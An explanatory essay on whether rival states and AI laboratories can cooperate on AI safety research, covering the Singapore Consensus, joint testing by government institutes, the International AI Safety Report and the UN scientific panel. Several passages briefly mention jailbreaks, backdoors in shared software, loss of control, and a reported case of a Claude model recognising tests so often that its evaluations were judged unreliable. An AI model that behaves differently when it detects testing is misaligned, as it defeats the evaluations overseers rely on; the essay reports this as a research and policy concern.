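If a laboratory finds that a popular safety test gives misleading results, it loses little by publishing the flaw. Its rivals will test their models better, but this won't make those models more capable. The laboratory also benefits from its rivals' better testing, because a serious accident with anyone's model could hurt people in many countries and turn the public against the whole industry. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls such work an "area of mutual interest". Its examples include agreed risk thresholds, records of serious incidents, and lessons about which company safety procedures work.

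Governments have acted on this logic before, even with nuclear weapons. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes how the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a catastrophe for Americans too, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Rivals also pool money for projects that none wants to fund alone, such as the ITER fusion reactor, though ITER is nine years behind schedule.

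A shared interest in a result does not mean that anyone will produce it. Each laboratory would benefit from better safety tests no matter who paid for them, so each may be tempted to wait for the others to fund them.

### The comparison with Boeing and Airbus

The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus compares AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. The comparison describes the incentive well, because a crash makes people nervous about flying no matter who built the aircraft, and a manufacturer gives away little by explaining a fault that it has to fix anyway.

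Even rivals such as the United States and China cooperate on air safety. After a China Eastern Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, American investigators joined the Chinese inquiry and helped recover the cockpit voice recording at a laboratory in Washington. But three years later the Chinese authorities had still not published a final report.

Song and colleagues write that aircraft makers share accident data voluntarily, but aviation also has binding rules. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, states must investigate accidents on their territory, and rules made under the convention let the country where the aircraft was designed take part. Manufacturers also need a regulator's certificate before an airliner can carry passengers. AI developers have few comparable duties, so aviation's record supports binding rules at least as much as voluntary sharing.

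AI incidents are also easier to hide than air crashes. If a model misbehaves in an internal test, its developer may be the only one who knows. Reports of AI incidents can also be more dangerous, because a detailed account of how a user got round a model's safeguards shows others how to do it again, whereas a report on a cracked turbine blade helps engineers prevent the next failure. And Boeing and Airbus come from allied countries, whose governments worry less than rivals would about what the other side might do with the information.

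### How the Singapore Consensus came about

Singapore convened the meetings behind both editions of the Consensus. For the first, a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft that drew on the International AI Safety Report and on research agendas from companies and government bodies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the American standards institute NIST. The committee sent the draft to every participant and revised it several times after comments in writing and at the meeting. SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the web page for the 2025 conference, calls the text a "living document" and invites further comments.

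A steering committee of 14 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated the text for the second edition by much the same process, with lead writers from Harvard, Cambridge and the Chinese organisation Concordia AI. So in both years, participants commented on a framework that a small group had already chosen. That group overlaps heavily with IDAIS. Three of the four IDAIS conveners sat on the 2025 committee, and all four sat on the 2026 one. Zhou Bowen, who had attended the Shanghai dialogue, also joined the committee in 2026.

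The contributors are a broader group than the IDAIS signatories. They include staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which do not appear on the first four IDAIS lists, and, in 2026, staff of several large Chinese companies.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April 2025 | 18–19 May 2026 |
| Participation | More than 100 people from 11 countries | More than 100 people from 13 countries |
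| Research areas | Risk assessment; development; control | Risk assessment; development; control; societal resilience |
| Chinese technology companies among the contributors' affiliations | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and RealAI |
| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents |

Risk assessment covers ways to estimate how likely and severe a harm is, including uplift studies, which compare people with and without an AI system. Development covers building systems that do what their designers specified, for example by training them to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Control covers monitoring a system after release and stepping in when it misbehaves.

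In the 2025 edition, societal resilience was a single paragraph at the end of the section on control. The 2026 edition made it a fourth area because growing numbers of incidents had convinced the drafters that prevention would not be enough. Resilience means preparing society for AI failures and misuse that are not prevented. It includes repairing software flaws faster, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and sharing reports of serious incidents. Models with published weights are a large part of the reason resilience is needed. The 2026 edition estimates that they trail the best closed models by only three to 12 months, and users can remove their safeguards fairly easily.

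The second edition also gives more weight to models' ability to tell when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, found so much of this awareness in one Claude model that Apollo did not consider its tests reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend). Developers in any country who rely on such tests have the same problem, so it is a natural subject for joint research.

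The Consensus is about research priorities and is "not a policy document", according to the text published by Singapore AISI. It excludes research on AI policy, which removes many of the subjects on which Washington and Beijing would be most likely to disagree. People can also agree to study a danger without agreeing how serious it is. The 2025 Consensus lists loss of control of AI as a research topic, even though it acknowledges that experts' estimates of the chance of this happening in the next several years ranged from implausible to likely.

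The breadth of the list helps explain why so many people could support it. Few contributors saw their own subject left out, and none had to decide which project should lose funding to another. The 2026 drafters did add a guide to the most urgent research in seven fields of policy, such as cyber misuse and child safety, but a ministry with money for three projects would still have to make most of the choices itself. The drafters also concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases the developers had too little incentive to use the methods, and joint research would not have given them one.

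### Which areas could rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues offer a more selective approach. They ask four questions about any proposed cooperation on technical safety:

1. Could it advance the most capable AI systems in the world, including in dangerous ways?
2. Could it help a rival to catch up or pull ahead?
3. Could it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid?
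4. Could it give a hostile partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software?

They then use these questions to judge four areas of research. Verification mechanisms are ways of checking claims about an AI system or the computers it runs on. Protocols are written procedures and good practices. Infrastructure means shared computers and software for safety research. Evaluations test what models can do and how safely they behave.

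| Area | Advances frontier AI | Helps a rival | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

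Protocols are best suited to joint research because writing them mostly means organising existing knowledge. A common definition of an "AI incident" reveals no secrets, and the incident line that Washington and Beijing planned in September 2026 would be of little use without one. The risk is political, because governments and companies have sometimes used international standards to favour their own industries. Bucknall and colleagues think, however, that Chinese abuse of the process has been the exception.

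Verification is also well suited to joint research, since a mechanism can be limited to confirming facts that both sides have already agreed to disclose. Each side is more likely to trust a tool that it helped to build. However, inspectors in a data centre could see more than they came to check, or one partner could build in a flaw that lets it fake compliance.

Infrastructure is the riskiest area for rivals to work on together because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that can run large safety experiments can also train a harmful model. Evaluations are also risky, because a good test of dangerous knowledge usually contains some of that knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues do not conclude that rivals should avoid either area. Many tests, such as those for false or biased answers, involve no secrets, and some testing software is already public.

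The ratings are the researchers' own judgements. The researchers did not measure leaks from past projects or weigh the benefits of cooperation, so a low-risk topic on their list could also be a low-value one. None of the 22 authors lists a Chinese affiliation, and Chinese officials might consider different things sensitive. The paper also isn't independent support for the Singapore Consensus. Bengio co-wrote the paper and helped to lead both editions of the Consensus, whose drafters cite the paper for the idea of mutual interest.

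Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents collected by April 2024. They found strong overlap on the need for AI systems to be transparent to users, and at least moderate overlap on every other major category of risk except privacy. Joint research on reliability would therefore address a concern that appears in both countries' documents. Research that involves monitoring individual users might make less progress.

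### A test protocol and a training method

Suppose laboratories in Beijing and California agree on how to test whether a chatbot gives false medical advice. They decide how many times to ask each question, who will score the answers, and which details of the model to record. None of this makes a chatbot more capable, and the subject has little to do with national security. Each laboratory can test its own model on its own computers, so neither has to give the other access. One side might still argue for scoring rules that favor its own companies' models, but the other can read the rules and object.

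The protocol becomes harder to share if it also includes methods for getting the best possible performance out of a model, a practice known as capability elicitation. Testers may miss a dangerous skill without these methods, but the same methods can improve the product. Researchers found that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and Bucknall and colleagues report that some developers have since built the instruction into their systems.

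Developing a training method together may be riskier still. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind of answers they prefer. This makes models more useful as well as less likely to produce harmful text. If two rival laboratories jointly developed a new method with both effects, they would advance the most capable systems, and the laboratory that was behind would probably gain more. They might also have to show each other how they train their best models. Such a project does badly on the first two questions and perhaps on the third, even though its purpose is safety.

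Bengio and colleagues (2026) see this problem in scalable oversight, the study of how people and weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. Scientists may need it to keep control of very capable AI, but a developer could also use it to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor. Bengio and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that all work on oversight makes AI safer. A government that refused every such project would avoid helping its rivals, but it would also give up joint work on one of the hardest safety problems. It would gain little by refusing if the researchers planned to publish the method anyway.

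### What researchers have done together so far

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which parties pursue agreed goals separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The Singapore Consensus mainly serves coordination. Its contributors wrote the text together, but it leaves the research it recommends to whoever will fund it.

Government institutes from friendly countries have gone further. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of their network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Members founded the network in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In early December 2025, they met in San Diego and confirmed a new mandate and its current name, the International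 Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that the United Kingdom coordinates the network.

The network has carried out at least three joint exercises. In the first, a pilot in November 2024, members used testing software from the United Kingdom and Singapore. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The same three countries led the third, on AI agents, and the network published the results in July 2025. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australia's Department of Industry,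 2025) lists the third exercise's subjects as leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (European Commission, 2025).

Members don't always take part in the joint testing exercises. UK AISI names nine participants in the third exercise, and the United States is not among them. The list may be incomplete, since Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* mentions ten participating countries.

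The members aimed to improve the tests, so the main results are methods rather than judgments about particular models. Two institutes that test the same model with different settings may get different scores and not know why. In 2026 the network completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers how to choose benchmarks, make scores comparable and keep adequate records. UK AISI reports that the guidance also includes advice on capability elicitation. The institutes evidently consider some general advice on the subject safe to share, even if particular techniques are not.

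This is real collaboration, but weak evidence about rivals, because most of the members are allies or close partners. The 2026 Singapore meeting had contributors from both sides, including staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes and the EU's AI Office, and two people from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. They produced a text together, and running a joint test would be a considerable step beyond that.

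Co-authorship is the best measure of the work American and Chinese researchers have done together. Using data from the Emerging Technology Observatory, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main foreign partner of American AI safety researchers and has stayed ahead since. They also found that a large majority of American safety research had no foreign co-author. A paper with authors in several foreign countries counts once for each country, so the countries' shares overlap.

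These figures show that scientists can cooperate while their governments compete. They are a poor guide to the present, because Bucknall and colleagues left out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024. They also can't show any effect of the IDAIS series, which began in October 2023. A count of papers gives a minor study of image recognition the same weight as a major result on controlling advanced AI, and it leaves out any research that companies and governments keep secret.

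### Would cooperation leak dangerous knowledge?

Even where rival countries have a mutual interest in cooperating, opponents can object that a rival will learn more from joint work than its partners intend. Scientists who work side by side pick up habits and shortcuts that never appear in a paper. Even ordinary commercial cooperation can have large effects. In 2015, a team at the research laboratory Microsoft had opened in China in 1998 introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced AI in general. A government that thinks it is ahead will be especially wary, since it has more to lose from an equal exchange.

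The simplest safeguard is to choose subjects that involve no secrets. Rivals could study why tests are unreliable, for example, without testing anything related to weapons. But this rules out research on some of the worst dangers. The IDAIS participants in London were most worried about cyberattacks and biological misuse, and good tests in these fields are likely to contain knowledge that governments want to protect. Even research on resilience, which sounds purely defensive, has this problem, because researchers may need to know exactly where a country's infrastructure is weak to estimate how much damage an AI-assisted attack could do to it.

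Scientists can also publish only part of their work. UK AISI describes a proposal from the Canadian institute for "selective disclosure", under which evaluators explain the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive data on weapons or cyberattacks and details of successful jailbreaks. This makes it harder for criminals to misuse the results and stops developers from training their models on the test questions. But outsiders cannot fully repeat the test, which matters more when they already distrust the people who ran it.

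Technology might solve some of this. Song and colleagues hope for a double-blind arrangement, in which an evaluator can test a model without seeing its parameters and the developer cannot see exactly which tests the evaluator runs. A Chinese institute could in principle test an American model this way without either side giving up its secrets. Researchers know that such secure systems are possible, but they still have to decide how much access each test needs and do the engineering. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have put less into practice than the methods allow, and that security sometimes makes scrutiny less thorough. An evaluator who finds in a double-blind test that a model is dangerous may be unable to look inside it to find out why.

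Bucknall and colleagues suggest guarding against hidden backdoors by developing shared tools in the open and paying people who find flaws. This would make sabotage harder to conceal but would not rule it out. They also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which lets member countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory. The sensors are certified and limited in resolution, and the host can inspect the aircraft before the flight. The treaty protects secrets by fixing in advance how much a visitor can see, but the United States still left for political reasons in 2020, as did Russia in 2021.

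Universities and governments also have rules for foreign research partnerships. They may require scientists to check a partner's military links, consult sanctions lists and find out whether export controls apply. Bucknall and colleagues think these checks involve too little scrutiny of the technology itself. A partner with a clean record can still learn something dangerous from some projects. Checks that were adequate when a field seemed harmless may also fail once the field becomes important to national security, as AI has.

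Refusing to share also carries a risk. Song and colleagues suggest that a company or country that discovers a serious criminal use for a new system might warn others so that they can prepare. It could do this without explaining how to bring out the dangerous ability. The recipients would then have to trust the warning or find the method themselves, and a government may do neither if it suspects that its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

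## What do government-backed scientific assessments add?

A government that suspects a rival of exaggerating a danger may be more willing to believe an assessment it helped commission. Two such assessments now cover AI: the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, and the reports of a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. For both, experts review existing research and run no new experiments.

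Governments that commission a scientific assessment decide what it covers. IDAIS participants can discuss deception at one meeting and cyberattacks at the next, but the General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military AI. Governments also have a say in who takes part, so the organisers can't invite only people who share their worries. The experts must report on a schedule, even when they have found nothing alarming. Their work has an official audience. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the 2026 safety report, and the UN panel presents its findings at a yearly meeting of member states.

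### How the International AI Safety Report is written

Countries at the Bletchley summit issued a political commitment, the Bletchley Declaration, and asked for a shared evidence base on advanced AI. The British government commissioned the work, and the secretariat is in the UK's AI safety institute, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Work done under an international mandate therefore depends heavily on British civil servants, though Mila, a research institute in Montreal, also supplies staff.

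Bengio chairs the report and has ultimate responsibility for it. For the 2026 edition he led a team of more than 30 writers, who drew on research published before December 2025. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), outside specialists commented on early drafts of the chapters. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to the Expert Advisory Panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to companies and civil society organisations, and adopted the comments they considered appropriate.

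Governments take part in this process through the advisory panel. In 2026 its members were nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU, and they gave "technical feedback only". They could point out errors or argue for a different emphasis, but only the chair and the writers decided the text.

Russell, Yao and Zhang were among the senior advisers, so all four IDAIS conveners contributed to the report. Eighteen companies reviewed the draft, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. None of the Chinese firms that build frontier models took part in this review, nor did any other Chinese company, although the Chinese government had an official channel for comments through its nominee to the advisory panel.

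The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes which safeguards exist and how well each works, and leaves the choice to governments. Yoshua Bengio, its chair, keeps his own policy views out of the findings and gives them as a researcher instead. In that role, he told the news site Transformer that an international agreement on AI is in countries' "rational interest", since each wants the others to follow some rules.

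### How the writers word a disagreement

On jobs, the writers state that economists "disagree on the magnitude of future impacts". Some expect new jobs to make up for those that AI destroys, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The early evidence they cite shows no effect on overall employment but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in exposed occupations such as writing. A minister can learn from this what economists disagree about, but not which view is more common.

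Experts also differ on the pace of AI progress, and here the report lists possible outcomes instead of camps. It calls it "plausible" that by 2030 progress could slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. Shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and AI systems that help with AI research could speed it up. Like "unduly" in the Beijing red lines, "plausible" is vague enough for people with very different expectations to accept. But the report also includes four scenarios from the OECD, as well as forecasts that its writers developed with the Forecasting Research Institute, so readers can examine specific assumptions.

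The 2025 and 2026 editions treat loss of control differently. The 2025 summary gives the same range of expert opinion on its likelihood as the 2025 Singapore Consensus, from implausible to likely. The 2026 summary says that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks" but are improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. It adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Statements like these give governments more to check than a range of opinions does, because other scientists can test them with experiments.

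### Did the United States back the 2026 edition?

The United States did not back the second edition of the International AI Safety Report. The best evidence is the report's front matter, which lists China, India and the United Kingdom among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States. The omission is unlikely to be a slip, because the list contains 29 countries, the same total the report gives elsewhere. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce. When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

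The US government has not explained publicly whether officials objected to the findings or simply wanted to do less through international bodies, so the lack of US backing does not show that it rejected the science. Nor does the report represent the views of the governments that did back it. American researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton still helped to write it, and the largest American developers reviewed it. Without US backing, however, no American official had a formal duty to read the drafts and argue about them, and an administration that dislikes a finding can more easily dismiss it as someone else's work.

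### The UN panel

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly decided to create a scientific panel on AI. It adopted the panel's rules without a vote on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in their personal capacity. Each year they must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they may add shorter briefs on particular themes.

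The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends 40 people for the panel, whom the General Assembly then appoints. He has to balance expertise, region and gender. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and nobody who works for the UN may serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and 34 other countries have one each.

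The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They chose Bengio, who is Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The members first met in March 2026, then held a three-day plenary in person and more than 60 meetings online. The panel's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July.

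The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) has a much wider scope than the safety report. It covers health, education, farming, human rights, children and the survival of minority languages, as well as cyberattacks and loss of control. On safety, the panel concluded that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. Developers largely design the tests of their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The panel also reports that few countries can do anything about this. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China has 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. Most countries, including many advanced economies, lack people who can assess a frontier model.

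The questions the members could not answer may be more useful to negotiators than their conclusions. They don't know how much AI has increased the risk that non-state groups will create a pandemic. They counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to voluntary codes, but found little evidence that any of them works in practice. A government therefore can't learn from the report which kind of AI agreement would be effective.

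The members also had some trouble staying non-prescriptive. They wrote that the "most urgent governance shift required" is from moderating content to regulating the design of the systems that spread it. That reads as a recommendation. They also called a UN-based platform for talks among developers, states and scientists "one promising option". They may well be right, but governments that already think the UN is overreaching will notice that this view comes from a UN panel.

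### What governments wanted from the panel and from Geneva

The process was calm in August 2025, but when the Secretary-General's list came before the Assembly in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 UN members did not vote.

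The American delegate called the panel and the planned Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no power to regulate, so her objection makes more sense as a worry about what might follow once a UN body has established an official account of the risks.

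Cyprus, speaking for the EU and other countries including Canada, Australia and South Korea, welcomed the panel and said its legitimacy would depend on its independence. The British delegate asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences of opinion, and to publish those procedures. In July the members stated that their report reflects a "broad consensus" and that none of them has to endorse every point, but they did not explain in the report how they had settled their disagreements.

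China urged the panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and skills, as a "core issue". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, asked for frameworks that would include those countries fairly, and regretted that anyone had called a vote. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because, its delegate said, the Russian member had links to a state-owned bank. In the UN's account of the meeting, no delegate asked the panel to say what AI systems should never be allowed to do.

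Governments had put these positions on record before the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations had received the panel's report, which has 386 references, five days earlier. Under the 2025 resolution, ministers speak in a separate segment, the panel presents its report, and governments, companies and others discuss seven set themes, ranging from safe and trustworthy systems to open-source software. Two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia in 2026, then draft a summary. Because the summary is the co-chairs' own, it can describe a government's position without that government having agreed to anything.

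The second Dialogue, which Mila says will take place in New York in May 2027, will go slightly further. Its co-chairs will hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN agreement that first called for the panel. The General Assembly may also decide at that review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

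### Who answers for the findings?

People who propose a scientific body for AI often have the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in mind. Two UN bodies created it in 1988, and its members are about 195 governments rather than scientists. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and an elected bureau chooses the authors. The authors write long chapters and revise them after rounds of comments from governments and other experts.

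In an unusual final step, delegates from the member governments meet for several days, with the authors in the room, and go through the summary for policymakers line by line. They approve each sentence by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a paragraph for hours. The authors can resist changes that would contradict their chapters. Governments "accept" the chapters as a comprehensive and balanced account without negotiating the text.

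| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the mandate | Countries at the Bletchley summit | UN General Assembly | World Meteorological Organization and UN Environment Programme |
| Governments' role in choosing experts | They nominate advisers | They appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list | They nominate authors and elect the bureau that selects them |
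| Who decides the wording | The chair and writers | The 40 members | The authors for the chapters; governments and authors together for the summary |
| Usual interval | About a year, with interim updates | A year, with thematic briefs | Six or seven years for a full set of reports |
| Policy advice | No specific recommendations | Non-prescriptive | Non-prescriptive |

Line-by-line approval commits governments to the findings. A delegation that has argued over a sentence for hours and then accepted it can't easily dismiss the science later as foreign propaganda, and negotiators can quote the sentence to one another without reopening the question. But approval takes time and sometimes removes content. In Berlin in 2014, IPCC delegates cut almost three-quarters of the draft summary's passage on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped write it.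 He thought they had removed whatever made any one government uncomfortable. The full chapter was kept, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

In such a session, delegates from Beijing and Washington would probably have weakened or removed three parts of the UN panel's report. The panel cites a study of 37 countries which found that language models rate countries with tighter control of the media more favourably. It warns that the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries could enable "authoritarian capture". It also writes that developers who publish a model's weights can do almost nothing to prevent misuse, a sensitive point for the Chinese companies that publish theirs and for some American ones. Because the experts needed nobody's approval, they could complete the report in the three months after their first meeting.

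Independence has the opposite weakness, because it lets governments reject an assessment without disputing its findings. The United States did not have to dispute any findings when it withdrew its name from one assessment and voted against the membership of the other. If American officials had spent a week approving a summary, they would have had to say which sentences they thought were false. But approving summaries does not guarantee a government's continued support. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC, after more than three decades of approving its summaries.

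The two AI assessments rely on independence rather than government approval, and for now this seems the better choice. Scientists' understanding of the risks is changing quickly, and a sentence that took 190 governments a week to agree on could be out of date within months. A short list of findings that have held up across several editions would be better suited to government approval. One could be the finding, accepted by the experts behind both reports, that current tests cannot reliably show that a frontier model is safe. Governments could try this at the consultations planned for 2027, although the resolution calls for agreement on priorities, not facts.

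### Duplication, speed and regional balance

Critics can fairly ask why both reports are needed. Bengio leads both, and at least two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the safety report. The UN panel cites that report repeatedly and borrows its "evidence dilemma," in which policymakers who act early may choose the wrong measures, while those who wait for proof may act too late. Agreement between the two reports should therefore not count as independent confirmation.

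The safety report narrowed its scope in response to the overlap. Its 2026 edition dropped the 2025 sections on bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and describes this focus as complementing the UN panel's broader work. The two still overlap on jobs, deepfakes and loss of control, but they differ in which countries are represented. Russia, Iran and Pakistan nominated nobody to the safety report's advisory panel, but each has a national on the UN panel. A government that would dismiss a document from a British secretariat might take a UN report more seriously, and Washington's recent behaviour suggests that the reverse can also be true.

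The speed of AI progress is a harder problem. According to research that the UN panel cites, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows three- to eightfold between one annual report and the next. The safety report's interim update of October 2025 argued that the field was moving "far too fast for a single annual report". A second update followed before the 2026 edition, and the UN panel plans to revise its report during the year and issue thematic briefs.

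More frequent updates help with facts about what AI can do. They help less with questions that take longer to answer, such as whether a regulation has reduced harm, because researchers have to study them before a panel can review the results. Fast work also leaves less time for checking. The UN members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where they presumably meant "unanimous". That mistake is harmless in a disclaimer, but a similar one in a finding about biological weapons would matter more. Some of the most important conclusions also stay accurate for longer. Developers controlled the evidence about their own models in 2023 and still do, and a six-month-old report describes that problem well enough.

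The UN panel is clearly more regionally balanced than its predecessor. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries, while only three of the 29 countries that nominated advisers to the safety report are African. According to Newsday, Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity. Members' nationalities are an imperfect measure of such equality. Hoda Heidari, listed under Iran, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, both teach in the United States, at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton respectively. They may bring a wider outlook than their American colleagues, but they do not give the Iranian or Senegalese government in-house expertise.

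The panel's members can also only review existing research, and they acknowledge that most evidence on AI's effects comes from rich, English-speaking settings. On jobs, they cite a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and a Danish study that found almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. They reasonably infer that institutions make a difference. Neither finding is much of a guide for a labour minister in Uganda or Burkina Faso, which both have a national on the panel, and better evidence will require funding for new studies.

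## How could scientific dialogue lead to a formal agreement?

Scientists cannot commit a state to a treaty, so their meetings can lead to one only by changing what governments believe, want or are able to do. Scholars of diplomacy describe several ways this might happen. Each requires different conditions and would leave different evidence, so a dialogue might succeed in one way and achieve nothing in the others.

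### A shared diagnosis

Governments sometimes don't know what their own interests are, especially when a problem is new and technical. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, argued that officials in this position turn to experts, who then help to define what the state wants. He called a network of such experts an epistemic community. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share four things:

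1. values that give them a reason to act;
2. beliefs about what causes the problem, and so about which policies would help;
3. tests for deciding whether a claim in their field is valid;
4. a policy project, meaning a set of practices directed at the problem, usually because they think people will be better off as a result.

The IDAIS signatories share values, a policy project and some beliefs about causes. They agree least on how to judge whether a claim is valid, because researchers have no accepted way to show that a frontier model is safe.

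Experts gain influence in this way only if officials recognize their own uncertainty. Haas thought it often takes a crisis to make officials ask for advice, although a scientific report that reaches the news can itself be the crisis. Experts keep their influence by taking posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem can persist after the crisis has passed.

In Haas's volume, some contributors expected leaders to defer to anyone with credible technical advice, while others expected them to accept only advice that served aims they already had. If the second view is right, a shared diagnosis would mostly help governments that already wanted an agreement. Haas also cites earlier studies that found scientists had only a slight and temporary influence on American policy. He adds that when experts split into factions, politicians tend to decide on political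 grounds. This is a problem for AI because some eminent researchers reject the fears that IDAIS exists to discuss.

Haas's contributors looked for this kind of influence by comparing the same officials over time, and by comparing countries with an active expert community to countries without one. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, objects that most later research examined single cases, which reveal little about how often such communities fail. For AI, the best sign would be Chinese and American officials starting to use terms that scientists had used first when they describe a danger to their domestic audiences. Siddiqui and colleagues compared what the two countries tell those audiences, and so left out international declarations. But they collected their documents only a month after the Beijing statement on red lines, which was too early for the documents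 to show whether the statement had any effect.

### A point to settle on

Two governments that agree about a danger can still fail to agree on a number. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. Most picked Grand Central station, and nearly all picked noon. Other places would have worked just as well, but each person expected the other to think of Grand Central. Schelling argued that negotiators also settle on such focal points, which may be round numbers, rivers or precedents.

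Haas includes "identifying salient points for negotiation" among the things experts do for governments. A list of red lines could become a focal point simply because each side knows the other has read it. The list need not be the best possible one, but it has to be prominent and simple, and both governments must prefer some agreement to none. Experts can prevent a focal point from forming by publishing too many candidates, as they have with computing thresholds, where no single figure stands out. A focal point can also do harm later if governments keep using a familiar number after it has become obsolete.

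The best evidence for this route would be an arbitrary detail that negotiators copied from a scientists' text. For example, a treaty that repeated the scientists' list of five lines in the same order would be much less likely to be a coincidence than one that prohibited AI systems from helping to build biological weapons, which its drafters could easily have thought of themselves.

### Ideas that travel with people

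Busy officials rarely understand a statement from the text alone, so somebody has to take it to them and answer questions. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* calls this help a "diplomatic subsidy". Outside experts do technical work that diplomats lack the time or training to do, and sometimes draft language that officials later refine. Founders Pledge advises philanthropists and recommends funding FAR.AI, which organised the first IDAIS meeting, so it has a stake in the idea.

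An official can also ask a participant to mention a possible concession and see how the other side reacts, which is called a trial balloon. Even if the reaction is bad, no government has made an offer. Participants on both sides usually brief their governments after a meeting, and the organisers expect them to.

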